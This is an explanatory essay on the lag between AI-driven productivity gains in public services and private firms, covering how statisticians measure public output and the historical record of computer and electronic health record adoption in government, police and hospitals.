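# How fast AI productivity gains reach public services compared with private firms

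## What is being forecast, and how is it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now draft letters, summarise medical consultations, write software and answer questions in ordinary language. Companies, hospitals, schools and government offices hope to use them to increase output per worker. Gains in public services would matter a lot because these services account for around 20% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) in the UK, a share comparable to most other Western economies, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025).

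AI tools take time to raise productivity in every sector, and the forecast is of how much longer they take in public services than in private firms. If a tool raises productivity in insurance companies four years after it becomes good enough to do the work, and in benefit offices after seven, the lag is three years. Productivity is output, adjusted for quality where possible, divided by the labour and other inputs used to produce it. The main difficulty is measuring output, because no customer pays a market price for a state school lesson or a benefit decision. Statisticians have to value these services some other way, and their choice of method can create a gap between the two sectors or hide one.

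### Which services count as public

Public services are healthcare, education and public administration. They are grouped by the kind of work they do and who funds it, regardless of who owns the provider. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses a similar definition, which covers services that government delivers or pays for, so a private nursery counts when the state funds its places.

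Ownership would be a poor way to separate public services from private firms. Many American hospitals and universities are private, and a private non-profit hospital may draw much of its income from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Comparing "public" with "private" also mixes ownership with the type of work, and either could cause delay. A city tax office and a bank differ in both. Public and private hospitals do much the same work, with similar patients, licensing rules and consequences when a diagnosis is wrong, while a private hospital and a bank are both privately owned but do different work. If public and private hospitals both adopt a tool late, the cause probably lies in medicine, and reforming the way government departments buy software would do little about it.

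The official UK totals cover defence, the police, courts, prisons and social care as well as healthcare, education and administration. They include education only up to age 19, so they leave out universities.

### From a capable tool to a better service

Several things have to happen before a tool that reads benefit claims and drafts decision letters can make the service better or cheaper. A supplier has to sell a version that can handle the office's claims on terms the law allows. The office has to approve and buy it, and caseworkers have to use it. Managers then have to reorganise the work around it. If each letter waits three days for a supervisor's signature, a tool that drafts it in a minute saves some typing but doesn't shorten the wait.

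Economists call the spending on the fourth step complementary investment. It covers the training, reorganisation and data work that a technology needs before it produces gains. The last step is conversion, in which the time a tool saves becomes more output, better quality or lower cost. Conversion can fail even when the earlier steps succeed, for example if caseworkers save an hour a day but lose it to extra meetings.

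Two different lags can arise along this path. The adoption lag is the time by which one sector takes up a technology later than another, where adoption means that an organisation acquires a tool for its work. The conversion lag is the time between taking up a technology and getting a measurable gain from it. Every sector has a conversion lag of its own, so the total delay of public services behind firms is

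total lag = adoption lag + (conversion lag in public services − conversion lag in firms)

Governments' lag behind firms in buying a technology and their lag in getting a gain from it after buying can have opposite signs. Suppose governments buy a technology two years before firms do, but take seven years to get a gain from it where firms take three. Their total lag is −2 + 4, or two years, though a survey of who bought first would suggest that governments were ahead. Firms are not generally quick to turn technology into gains either. Attewell (1994), in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, reviewed research on American industry, which had spent about $61 billion on computer hardware in 1990 alone, and found that many of the studies detected little or no productivity gain.

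Workers can start using AI before their organisation adopts it. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. In their EU sample, 65% had used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The team recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members may be more comfortable with technology than most people, so the 65% is probably too high for the workforce as a whole. Still, individual use exceeded reported organisational adoption in all four regions studied.

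Individual use should be treated separately from adoption. It covers any worker who uses a tool for the job, whether or not the employer supplied it. A teacher who plans lessons with a free chatbot skips approval and purchase, which can bring use forward by years. This probably does less to speed up reorganisation, since a teacher acting alone can't change the timetable. The same technology in the same school can therefore have two starting dates, one for individual use and one for adoption.

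### The shape of the spread

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off as the last likely users come in. The usual formula for this diffusion curve is

a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here a(t) is the share of organisations (or of workers, depending on the measure) that use the technology at time t. K is the ceiling at which the curve levels off, and it can be well below 100% if the tool is no use to some organisations or workers. The constant e is about 2.718, r sets how fast adoption spreads, and t0 is the midpoint, the date when the share reaches half of K and grows fastest.

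The formula assumes that the share grows at a rate of r × a × (1 − a/K). The a represents contact with existing users, from whom others learn, and the bracket is the fraction of potential users who have not yet adopted. Growth is therefore slow early on, when there are few users to learn from, and again later, when few potential users remain. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, which is five and a half years at r = 0.8 and nearly nine at r = 0.5.

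If two sectors share the same K and the same r, the adoption lag is the difference between their midpoints, a single number. Otherwise the lag depends on where along the curve one looks. Some invented figures make the point. Let both sectors have a ceiling of 90%. Firms have r = 0.8 and reach their midpoint in year 4; public services have r = 0.5 and reach theirs in year 5. Solving the formula for t gives the date at which each sector passes a given share:

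| Share of organisations using the tool | Firms | Public services | Public services behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | year 1.4 | year 0.8 | −0.6 years (ahead) |
| 50% | year 4.3 | year 5.4 | 1.2 years |
| 80% | year 6.6 | year 9.2 | 2.6 years |

So one researcher could correctly report that government leads, while another, using the same pair of curves, correctly reports that it trails by more than two years. If the ceilings differ, one sector will never reach some shares, and the lag at those shares is undefined. A claim that public services are "three years behind" is therefore incomplete without the share at which the lag is measured.

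The curve describes only take-up. A sector can reach its take-up ceiling without any gain in productivity, so finding out whether productivity has risen requires measuring the sector's output.

### Valuing output without a price

Statisticians can use the price of a loaf of bread as its value. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the price in a competitive market settles where the cost of production (including a margin) meets the benefit the buyer expects. A service that is free to the user has no such price, so statisticians estimate its value from either the cost of producing it or the benefit it provides.

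Measuring a public service by its cost relies on the convention that output equals inputs. If a government spends £1 billion on a service, after allowing for inflation, statisticians record £1 billion of output. Measured productivity, which is output divided by input, is therefore always one, however much the service changes. Adding an assumed profit margin doesn't solve this, because measured productivity would then depend only on that assumption. The UK Statistics Authority treats the convention as an inferior method, to be used only where stronger ones aren't available.

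The alternative is to count what the service does. ONS builds what it calls a cost-weighted activity index, which adds up the growth in each activity weighted by that activity's share of spending:

output index = w1 × R1 + w2 × R2 + …

Each w is an activity's share of cost in the starting year, and each R is its volume relative to that year. For example, a clinic might spend 80% of its money on operations and 20% on consultations. If operations rise by 5% and consultations by 20%, the index is 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1.08, so output has grown by 8%. For schools, the activity is the number of pupils, adjusted for attendance. For benefits, it is mostly the number of claims or recipients. For criminal investigations, it is the number of closed cases, and a case that ends in a charge has a heavier weight than one closed without a suspect.

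Cost weights can hide the gains from labour-saving tools. If a hospital moves 100 procedures from an overnight stay costing £5,000 to a day visit costing £2,000, and patients do just as well, it saves £300,000. With plain cost weights, however, output and inputs both fall by 60%, so measured productivity does not change. In March 2025, ONS introduced equal weights for equivalent care that hospitals deliver in different ways, which makes this move a productivity gain of 150%. It made a similar change for Universal Credit, the benefit that has replaced several older British ones. But statisticians have to notice each substitution and decide that the two versions are equivalent. If AI moves a lot of work from expensive channels to cheaper ones, they will face that decision often, and the gains will be missing from the figures until they make it.

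Counting also misses changes in quality. The UK Statistics Authority gives the example of a factory that makes one good brick this year and two broken ones next year. The count doubles, but output falls to nothing because nobody would pay for broken bricks. Likewise, two botched operations are no improvement on one successful one. Statisticians therefore adjust for quality by multiplying the count by an index of how good the service was, so a 1% rise in quality adds as much to measured output as a 1% rise in volume.

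In the UK the adjustment draws on different evidence for each service. For hospital procedures, ONS uses survival soon after an operation, estimates of the health gained, waiting times and patients' ratings of their care. For schools it uses attainment and measures of pupils' wellbeing. For benefits it uses rates of fraud and error, and for tax collection it uses the gap between the tax due and the tax paid.

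Adjusting for quality can turn a rise in output into a fall. In courts, prisons, probation and the fire service, ONS found that the volume of output rose by 2.9% in 2023. After the adjustment, output fell by 4.7% because court delays, reoffending and violence in prisons had all got worse.

All of these indicators are imperfect. The Productivity Institute, a UK research body, points out that pupils' results also depend on home life, mental wellbeing and motivation, so schools are only partly responsible for changes in exam scores. ONS also had no new patient-reported outcomes for its 2023 health estimates, so it used fixed historical proportions.

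### A hundred caseworkers

An office of 100 caseworkers decides 50,000 claims a year, or 500 each. After it brings in an AI tool, 90 caseworkers can decide the same number, or about 556 each. If decisions are counted directly, output per worker has risen by 11%. Under the convention that output equals inputs, the 10% fall in labour is recorded as a 10% fall in output, so measured productivity does not change and the office's recorded contribution to GDP shrinks.

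Now suppose the office keeps all 100 people and uses the spare time to check evidence more carefully. It still decides 50,000 claims, but its error rate falls from 10% to 5%, so correct decisions rise from 45,000 to 47,500. Neither the cost convention nor a plain count shows any improvement, but a quality adjustment based on error rates shows a gain of about 5.6%.

| What the office does with the saved time | Output equals inputs | Direct count | Count adjusted for quality |
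|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staff decide the same claims equally well | 0% | +11% | +11% |
| 100 staff decide the same claims with half the errors | 0% | 0% | +6% |

These figures divide output by staff alone. The ONS measure for public services divides by all inputs, including purchased goods and services and the wear on buildings and equipment. If caseworkers make up 70% of the office's costs, losing a tenth of them cuts total inputs by 7%. If the tool costs 2% of the old budget, the net cut is 5% and the productivity gain is about 5%, less than half of the 11% gain in output per worker. If output is simply the number of claims handled, the office that chose better decisions appears about 2% less productive, because it pays for the tool and handles the same number of claims.

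Measured productivity can also rise sharply without any new tool. In 2023 the productivity of British benefits administration rose by 10.6%, close to the gain in the caseworker example. The ONS attributes this to a 7.4% fall in inputs, probably because fewer temporary staff stayed on, and to growing activity in Universal Credit as claimants moved over from older benefits. Attributing a similar rise to AI would require a comparison with an office that didn't use it.

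### The UK record

ONS, which has one of the more developed sets of these statistics, estimates that total public service productivity grew by an average of only 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019, or about 4.5% over the 22 years. It published that estimate in November 2023 and kept it in March 2025 after reworking many of its methods. Productivity declined slightly until 2010 and then rose steadily. ONS's 2025 revision put growth from 2010 to 2019 at 0.9% a year, while its latest annual article gives 0.7% a year for the decade to 2019.

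The 0.2% figure doesn't prove that two decades of computers did nothing for public services. Even in 2023, after several improvements, ONS measured only 61.9% of public service output directly. For nearly all the rest, including defence and immigration, it assumed that output equals inputs, so the measured productivity of those services can't grow. If AI raised true productivity by 5% in every service, the measured total would rise by only about 3%.

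The convention also applies to care that the National Health Service (NHS) pays other organisations to provide, which is about 12% of health output. But ONS measures most NHS hospital output by activity. So the same operation can show a productivity gain when an NHS hospital performs it but none when the NHS pays another organisation to do it.

The measured trend also depends on the method. When ONS introduced a new way of counting benefits work, it revised its estimate of annual productivity growth in that service for 2010 to 2019 from −0.5% to +1.0%.

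The pandemic then sharply reduced output, and public service productivity has not fully recovered. In the accredited statistics, productivity rose by 1.4% in 2023 but was still 4.1% below its 2019 level. Provisional estimates released on 6 November 2026 show it rising by 0.7% in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025, which left it 2.9% below 2019. In the year to June 2026 it grew by 0.3%, with output up by 2.0% and inputs by 1.6%. In healthcare, the largest service at almost 40% of spending, productivity grew by 0.7%.

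AI could have affected these figures without the effect being detectable. ONS's central estimate of 2025 growth is 0.5%, cut from 0.9% in its previous release, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9% to +2.9%. A tool that added half a percentage point across all public services would be a big national achievement, but its effect would be no larger than an ordinary revision. The recent estimates also hold quality at its 2023 level, because the data for the adjustment arrive about two years late. If AI made decisions more accurate in 2025 without changing their number, it added nothing to the published growth for 2025 or 2026. The accredited figures for 2023 came out in March 2026, and on that timetable the ones for 2026 would appear in spring 2029.

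The rest of the economy seems to have done better. The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2026* puts output per hour across the whole UK economy 4.6% above its 2019 level in the second quarter of 2026. Slow productivity growth in public services also leads to what economists call cost disease, the rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows more slowly than the rest of the economy's.

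But subtracting one of these figures from the other does not give a lag, because the whole-economy figure is value added per hour worked and includes public services, while the public service figure is total output divided by all inputs. ONS warns that the two kinds of estimate are not comparable. Private services are also hard to measure, since a bank that gives customers more helpful answers at the same price may show no gain. Even so, if an insurer halves its claims staff, the result will usually appear in its costs and sales within a year or so. If a benefits office halves its errors, the change may take three years to appear in any statistic. A similar improvement at an immigration office would never appear while its output is still set equal to its inputs. Part of any lag found in national statistics is therefore a delay in measurement.

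## Did governments take up computers later than firms?

Any lag in government has to be measured against private firms, which gained little from computers at first. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Economists came to call this mismatch between the spread of computers and slow productivity growth the Solow paradox.

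### How long firms waited

Computers added little to growth at first because they were still scarce. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists among the common explanations that computers were too small a share of the economy's equipment to move national figures much. The economic historian Paul David reports, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), that computers supplied about 0.6% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. But scarcity doesn't explain why growth in the rest of the economy slowed so sharply, and David thought something else was also going on.

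He suggested that a technology with many uses raises productivity only after firms have rebuilt their work around it, and his main example was the electric motor. Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but by the end of the 1880s electric motors made up less than 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of American factories. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it didn't pass 50% until the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929, some forty years after the first power stations.

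In the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, the economist Tim Harford explains the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a central shaft, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor but kept the shaft saved disappointingly little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor, so that machines could stand in the order the work required and each could stop when nobody needed it. To do this, owners had to change the building, the production process, and how they recruited, trained and paid workers.

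David calculated that small factory motors spread at about 26% a year from 1899 to 1914, and that computers spread at almost exactly the same rate from 1979 to 1997, but he thought such matches were more likely coincidence than a sign of a common mechanism. He did conclude from the history that a cost-saving technology brings its largest productivity gains after its spread has passed the halfway mark. Disappointment in the late 1980s was therefore premature, though he did not claim that a surge had to follow.

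He also described how offices adopted computers without reorganising their work. In the 1970s suppliers sold machines built for one job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose personal computers replaced them during the 1980s. These were more flexible, but owning one could cost ten times its purchase price, and writing a business letter now also involved company templates, file servers, backups and somebody to fix the equipment. Staff produced better-looking documents, but the office divided up its work in much the same way.

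The best evidence on how long the gains took comes from individual companies. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They estimated how much extra output firms got when their stock of computers grew, after allowing for labour and other capital. Computers returned about as much as other equipment over one year, but their contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years.

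Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Computing Productivity* (2000), a longer draft covering about 600 firms, measures computers' contribution to output as an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when computer capital rises by 1%. In one set of estimates, the elasticity climbed steadily from 0.009 for growth measured over one year to 0.044 for growth measured over seven. Dividing the elasticity by computers' share of the value the firms produced, about 1%, gives the return on computing. An extra dollar's worth of computing brought in about 90 cents of output over one year and about $4.40 over seven, while economists expect an extra dollar's worth of an ordinary input to bring in about a dollar.

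Brynjolfsson and Hitt doubt that computers alone produced the $4.40. They think firms also spent years redesigning work and training staff, and that the recorded cost of computers leaves out this expense. They cite a wholesaler that installed a computerised inventory system and then restructured how it handled stock. Its productivity grew by more than 9% a quarter. Total inventories hardly fell, because the firm used the new system to carry many more products, so the size of its inventories didn't reflect most of the gain.

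Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute this pattern to reorganisation, but measurement error is another possible explanation. Errors in measuring a firm's computers affect one-year changes more than seven-year ones, which would make short-run returns look too small. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt used a statistical method that corrects for such errors, the short-run estimates rose, and in one version most of the growth in returns came within the first three years. They found no similar growth for research and development spending, which suggests that the pattern is particular to computers. Large firms probably took about five to seven years to get the full gain, with part of it arriving sooner.

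The gains were also very uneven, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that they depended more on the firm than on the industry. Harford summarises their work as showing that many companies got little or nothing from computers while others did very well. Some economists doubted that the gains had spread far. Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that productivity had grown enormously in the industries that made computers, with little sign of extra growth in the industries that used them. The firm data are inconclusive on this for the heaviest users, because many banks and insurers didn't report the figures the study needed and so dropped out. A public service that took seven years to benefit from computers would have been slower than the best firms but much faster than many others.

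### The productivity J-curve

If firms spend years reorganising before they benefit, their recorded productivity should fall and then rise. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain this pattern in terms of what statisticians count.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 units a year. It buys computers and moves 10 people off the line to redesign the work, so output falls to 900 and recorded labour productivity drops by 10%. But those 10 people have also been producing a better way of working that the firm will use for years. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, as they would a new machine, output would have fallen much less. Later, all 100 workers return to the line and make 1,150 units a year. Recorded productivity is now 15% above where it started, but this overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on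 the earlier redesign, which nobody recorded as an input.

The J-curve is the path of this measurement error over time. Recorded productivity growth is too low while firms build up unrecorded assets and too high once they start to use them. The error disappears when both the spending and the stock of assets settle down, even though firms go on spending. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that counting the unrecorded assets that went with computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

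A similar curve would be hard to detect in public services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden assets from the stock market. If a firm's value rises by more than its recorded investment, they treat the difference as investment that the accounts missed. This method can't be applied to a benefits agency, which has no share price. Where statisticians assume that output equals inputs, the figures would show no dip or recovery. Where they count claims or operations, the figures would show the full dip, because the same number of staff would decide fewer claims. A government office partway through a sensible reorganisation could therefore look either unchanged or worse, depending on the measure.

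### Who had more computers

The record on personal computers does not show governments buying later than firms. In *Organizational Adoption of Microcomputer Technology*, Bretschneider and Wittmer (1993) compared public and private bodies using a large national survey of data processing organisations in the United States. Public organisations had more microcomputers (desktop machines, then new) per employee. The difference remained after they allowed for each organisation's size, experience with computers, current spending on them, purchasing practices and type of work.

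They offered two possible reasons. Government work involves a lot of information, such as records of taxpayers, claimants and licences, so there is more for a computer to do. Public employers also pay less, so they may offer computers as a perk in place of salary. Computers bought to handle records should help an agency get more done, but those bought as perks for managers may not.

The comparison also controls for purchasing practices, so it treats public and private bodies as if they bought equipment in the same way. This partly removes any delay caused by government purchasing rules. The finding is therefore good evidence that governments wanted computers at least as much as firms did, but weaker evidence about how quickly an ordinary agency could get them.

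Bretschneider later argued more broadly, in Brookings' *Idea to retire*, that late adoption by governments is a myth. He noted that the private organisations most like governments in their use of personal computers were those with heavy information needs, such as insurers and financial firms, and suggested that governments may also have led in the spread of large computers some 20 years earlier. He argued that written rules, though usually thought to slow offices down, can help a new tool spread because they force an organisation to decide early what the tool is for and give new employees a standard way to use it.

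His more recent evidence is weaker. In a 2015 survey of over 3,000 workers, 59% of government respondents and 55% of those in private firms said their organisation formally used social media. If the respondents were divided evenly among the private, public and non-profit sectors, the margin of error on that four-point difference would be about four points. The result is more naturally read as a tie, which is still inconsistent with a long government lag.

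Official figures on computer use show the same pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) reports that 69.1% of American government workers used a computer at work in October 2003, against 53.5% of private employees. The Bureau's industry breakdown, *Employed persons who used a computer or the Internet at work*, shows that computer use in government was well above the private average but below that in the most computerised industries.

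| Group of workers, October 2003 | Used a computer at work |
|---|---|
| Private financial activities | 82.4% |
| State government | 73.5% |
| All government | 69.1% |
| Federal government | 67.5% |
| Local government | 67.2% |
| Private education and health services | 62.2% |
| All private employees | 53.5% |
| Private manufacturing | 51.9% |
| Private leisure and hospitality | 30.4% |

Private hospitals and schools count as public services too, but moving private education and health into that group shrinks the gap only slightly, to about 66% for public services and 52% for the rest of private employment.

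Much of government's 15.6-point lead in computer use came from the jobs people did. More than half of government workers were managers or professionals, compared with 30.9% of private employees. Across all employers, 79.6% of managers and professionals used a computer, compared with about 43% of other workers. If managers and professionals made up exactly half of government workers, these national rates would put computer use at about 61% in government and 54% among private employees. The mix of jobs therefore accounts for roughly 7 of the 15.6 points. This division of jobs is crude, and a finer one would probably account for more, since clerks used computers far more than cooks or builders did.

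The survey is limited as evidence of a lag because an employer with more desk jobs has a higher ceiling on its diffusion curve. A larger share of its staff can be using computers at a given date even if it started later. Finding out who was earlier would require comparing people in the same job, such as accountants in government and in firms. The survey does rule out one strong version of the popular belief, that government offices in 2003 still worked largely on paper while business had moved on.

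Averages across government also hide some very late adopters. Garicano and Heaton (2007), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, traced computer use in American police departments from 1987 to 2003. Many of the largest departments already had computers in 1987, but only two of the more than 2,200 departments with 100 or fewer employees reported using any. Mid-sized departments caught up by 1990, but the smallest lagged until near the end of the period. Many small shops were presumably late too, so a fair comparison of the sectors has to match organisations by size as well as by occupation.

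The one hint of a general lag concerns the federal government. Lehr and Lichtenberg (1996), in *Computer Use and Productivity Growth in Federal Government Agencies, 1987 to 1992*, found that agencies greatly expanded their computing and moved from central machines to cheaper distributed ones. They describe these trends as similar to those in large private firms over the same years, though "perhaps lagging" them. That finding is tentative, and large private firms are a demanding comparison. Federal agencies may well have trailed the biggest companies while governments in general were ahead of the average employer.

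### What governments gained from them

If governments acquired computers about as early as firms did, any overall lag must have come mostly from taking longer to turn them into productivity gains. The evidence on this is mixed, and the studies vary a lot in quality.

The most favourable result is for the federal government. Lehr and Lichtenberg matched official figures on output per employee at 44 agencies with a market research firm's data on the computers each agency owned. They estimated an output elasticity of 0.06, which means that 10% more computer capital goes with about 0.6% more output, other inputs being equal. A fivefold increase goes with about 10% more. The return on each extra dollar depends on how much the agency was already spending. An elasticity of 0.06 implies $6 of output per extra dollar if computing accounted for 1% of the value of the agency's output, and $2 if it accounted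 for 3%.

*Computer Use and Productivity Growth in US Federal Government Agencies, 1987–92* (Lehr and Lichtenberg 1998), the published version, reaches a similar conclusion. Agencies whose computing grew faster also had faster productivity growth, after controlling for pay, other spending per employee and the number of staff. Lehr and Lichtenberg consider this consistent with computers earning higher returns than other kinds of capital, though in 1996 they called their results on this point "not conclusive". The sample included only 44 agencies, all with measurable output, and well-run agencies may have been better at both buying computers and raising output. Still, the gains appeared within five years, no slower than in the large firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied over nearly the same period.

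State governments also seemed to do well, but this result deserves much less weight. In *Are Computers Boosting Productivity?*, Lee and Perry (1999) had no direct measure of what state governments produce, so they used gross state product, the value of everything public and private employers in the state produce. They reasoned that a better-run government helps businesses do better. Using data for all 50 states from 1990 to 1995, they related gross state product to the government's computers, staff, other capital and other spending, with population as a proxy for the private sector's contribution. They included separate terms for each state and each year to account for fixed differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

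Lee and Perry estimated that the elasticity of state output with respect to government computers was 0.016 when they valued the computers at market prices and 0.028 when they measured processing power. These small elasticities imply large effects because they apply to a state's entire economy. In a hypothetical state with an output of $100 billion and $200 million of government computers, an elasticity of 0.016 implies that spending another $20 million on computers would raise output by about $150 million every year. It seems more likely that something else drove both computer spending and output, such as a boom that filled the state's treasury. Lee and Perry tested for this kind of reverse causation and didn't detect it, but they had only six years of data and no measure of private investment.

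Lee and Perry also found that states with a chief information officer, a senior official in charge of computing across government, got more from their computers than other states. States that left computing to a committee did no better than states with no arrangement, perhaps because department heads on a committee are slow to agree. But 82% of the states had a chief information officer and only three relied on a committee alone, so these comparisons depend on a small number of states. Lee and Perry found no extra benefit a year after the spending, and their data covered too short a period to test for one after five years.

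The police study is the strongest of the three, partly because it follows the same organisations for so long. Garicano and Heaton combined the FBI's records of crimes and arrests with a survey, run about every three years, of roughly 3,000 of the country's 19,000 law enforcement agencies. For each department they calculated the share of nine tasks, such as dispatch, crime analysis and keeping arrest records, that it did with computers. The average share rose from 11% in 1987 to 64% in 2003. Their main measure of output was the clearance rate, the number of crimes for which police made an arrest divided by the number reported.

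When the two economists compared each department with itself over time, they found no detectable link between computer use and the share of crimes solved. This suggests that departments with more computers solved more crimes because departments with higher clearance rates had bought more computers, not because the computers had raised the rates. Computer use in the previous survey, usually three years earlier, also had no detectable effect on clearance rates or crime. Computers did go with changes in organisation. Departments that went from using them for none of the nine tasks to all of them tended to have 6% to 9% more staff, more training, more written policies and a larger share of employees in technical support.

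Computers even made the police look worse. Departments that began keeping records on computers reported about 10% more offences. The rise came in crimes such as larceny, which often go unreported or unrecorded, while homicides and car thefts, which are almost always recorded, showed no clear change. Garicano and Heaton concluded that officers were probably just filing more reports, which raised recorded crime and put downward pressure on the clearance rate without any change in actual crime. After they corrected for this, the effect of computers on crime was close to zero, so the extra reporting was not hiding a gain.

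The departments that did benefit were the ones that changed how they worked. In 1994 the New York Police Department introduced Compstat, a system in which commanders met regularly to review maps of recent crime and had to show that they understood the patterns and were acting on them. Other cities copied it. Garicano and Heaton counted a department as having this kind of system if it combined five things: computerised crime data and analysis, a problem-solving approach to policing, the use of results to set priorities and judge performance, responsibility assigned by area, and better-educated officers.

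Departments with all five practices had less crime and clearance rates about 2.2 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly a tenth on the 22% average. Each practice alone, including computerised crime analysis, had almost no effect. This would make sense if the value of a crime map depends on a commander having both the authority and a reason to move officers.

The evidence for the Compstat result is weaker than the evidence that computers alone did little. The survey asked about these practices only from 1997, so Garicano and Heaton had to compare different departments and couldn't follow a department before and after it changed. A well-led force may be more likely to adopt Compstat and may also solve more crimes for other reasons, in which case the 2.2-point estimate is too high. The answers were also erratic, with Little Rock's police reporting that they used a particular problem-solving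 method in 1997, 1999 and 2003 but not in 2000. Garicano and Heaton call the finding "only suggestive", and other researchers have disputed how much Compstat did to reduce crime in New York.

Even with those doubts, the pattern closely resembles the one in private firms, where some companies reorganised and gained a lot while others bought the same machines and gained little. The conversion lag is also hard to state as a single number, because a police department that reorganised might have gained within a few years, while one that didn't could go sixteen years without gains. Garicano and Heaton suggest that the cost of changing everything at once, opposition from police unions and the slow spread of knowledge about the method kept more departments from reorganising. Firms face similar obstacles, but a firm that fails to adapt may lose customers to one that does, and police departments don't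 face that competition.

Police work and federal administration are only part of public services. Hospitals and schools employ far more people than tax offices do, and they too had disappointing results, with electronic records and classroom computers respectively.

### Why an early lead may not last

Most of this evidence is about whether organisations had computers, and all of it except the small social media survey ends in 2003. Critics of government today usually complain instead that agencies run old software and were slow to move to cloud services, in which a supplier runs the programs on its own machines and updates them continually. The number of computers per employee does not measure either problem. The 2003 survey would count a clerk who spent all day at a terminal connected to a 1970s mainframe as a computer user, just like someone using the latest software.

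Early adoption could cause a later delay. Brynjolfsson and Hitt expected firms that had relied heavily on mainframes to find the next generation of networked computers harder to adopt, because conversion would be slow and costly, while firms already using networks could add to them. David likewise noted that the stock of old mainframe software kept growing for decades without anyone rewriting it for faster machines. If governments were early buyers of large computers, as Bretschneider suggests, they would have had many old systems to replace, and systems that hold tax or pension records are risky to switch off.

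Having computerised first might explain how governments could lead in personal computers and later lag in cloud services, but this is a conjecture. The microcomputer findings don't rule out a lag in cloud services, and the existence of some very old government systems isn't enough to show one, because banks and insurers also bought mainframes early and kept them. A proper test would compare cloud software use in public and private organisations of similar size that do similar work, as Bretschneider and Wittmer did for desktop machines. It would also need to record the age of the systems being replaced, to separate the effect of being a government from the effect of having computerised first.

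## Why did electronic records bring hospitals only modest gains?

American doctors and hospitals computerised their billing long before they computerised their patients' charts. By 2008 nearly all doctors ran the business side of their practices on computers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008). But in 2006 only about 12% of doctors and 11% of hospitals had an electronic health record (a digital version of a patient's chart) with most of the recommended functions. A full system also lets doctors order drugs and tests on screen, warns them of dangerous drug combinations and sends information to other clinics.

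### How many hospitals had them

Estimates of adoption in this period vary widely because researchers defined an electronic record in different ways. In the best-known estimate, Jha and colleagues reported in 2009 that 9% of hospitals had a "basic" system in 2008. They counted a hospital only if it had all ten components on their list, so a hospital with nine counted as not having a basic system. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020) reanalyzed the same survey in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* and found that the median hospital had six of the ten components and the most common number was eight.

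| Measure of adoption by US hospitals in 2008 | Result |
|---|---|
| Had all ten components of a basic system | 9% |
| Said they had fully implemented a record system | 17% |
| Had reached the midpoint of an industry scale | 42% |
| Average share of the ten components in place | 58% |
| Said they had at least partly implemented a system | 73% |

Adoption estimates also depend on which hospitals are counted. Two research teams used the same American Hospital Association survey to measure full implementation in 2007 and got 13% and 21.7%. The higher figure covers only hospitals that also answered an industry survey of technology, and those hospitals tend to be larger. Depending on the definition, adoption among hospitals in the late 2000s was either just beginning or more than half complete. Anyone measuring a lag between hospitals and firms would first have to choose a definition and a set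 of hospitals.

### What the federal payments did

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records and show that they were making "meaningful use" of them. Everson and colleagues report that 98% of eligible hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, an average of about $3.3 million each.

Adoption then rose quickly. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-pandemic assessment*, found that the share of hospitals with a basic system rose from 6.6% in 2009 to 81.2% in 2019, and the share with a comprehensive one from 3.6% to 63.2%. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* gives a larger rise of 87 percentage points between 2008 and 2021, but part of that rise comes from a change of definition. Its series counts hospitals with a particular set of functions until 2013 and hospitals with a government-certified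 product from 2014.

Some of this growth would have happened without the payments. Adoption in Chinese hospitals, which had no part in the American scheme, rose from 18.6% in 2007 to 85.3% in 2018, according to *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China*. To measure the effect of the payments, Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and a Harvard colleague compared 4,268 hospitals that qualified with 851 that didn't. Adoption at qualifying hospitals had been rising by 3.2 percentage points a year, and it rose by 14.2 points a year after the payments began, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Adoption also sped up at the other hospitals, but by much less, and the difference between the groups came to about 8 points a year for five years.

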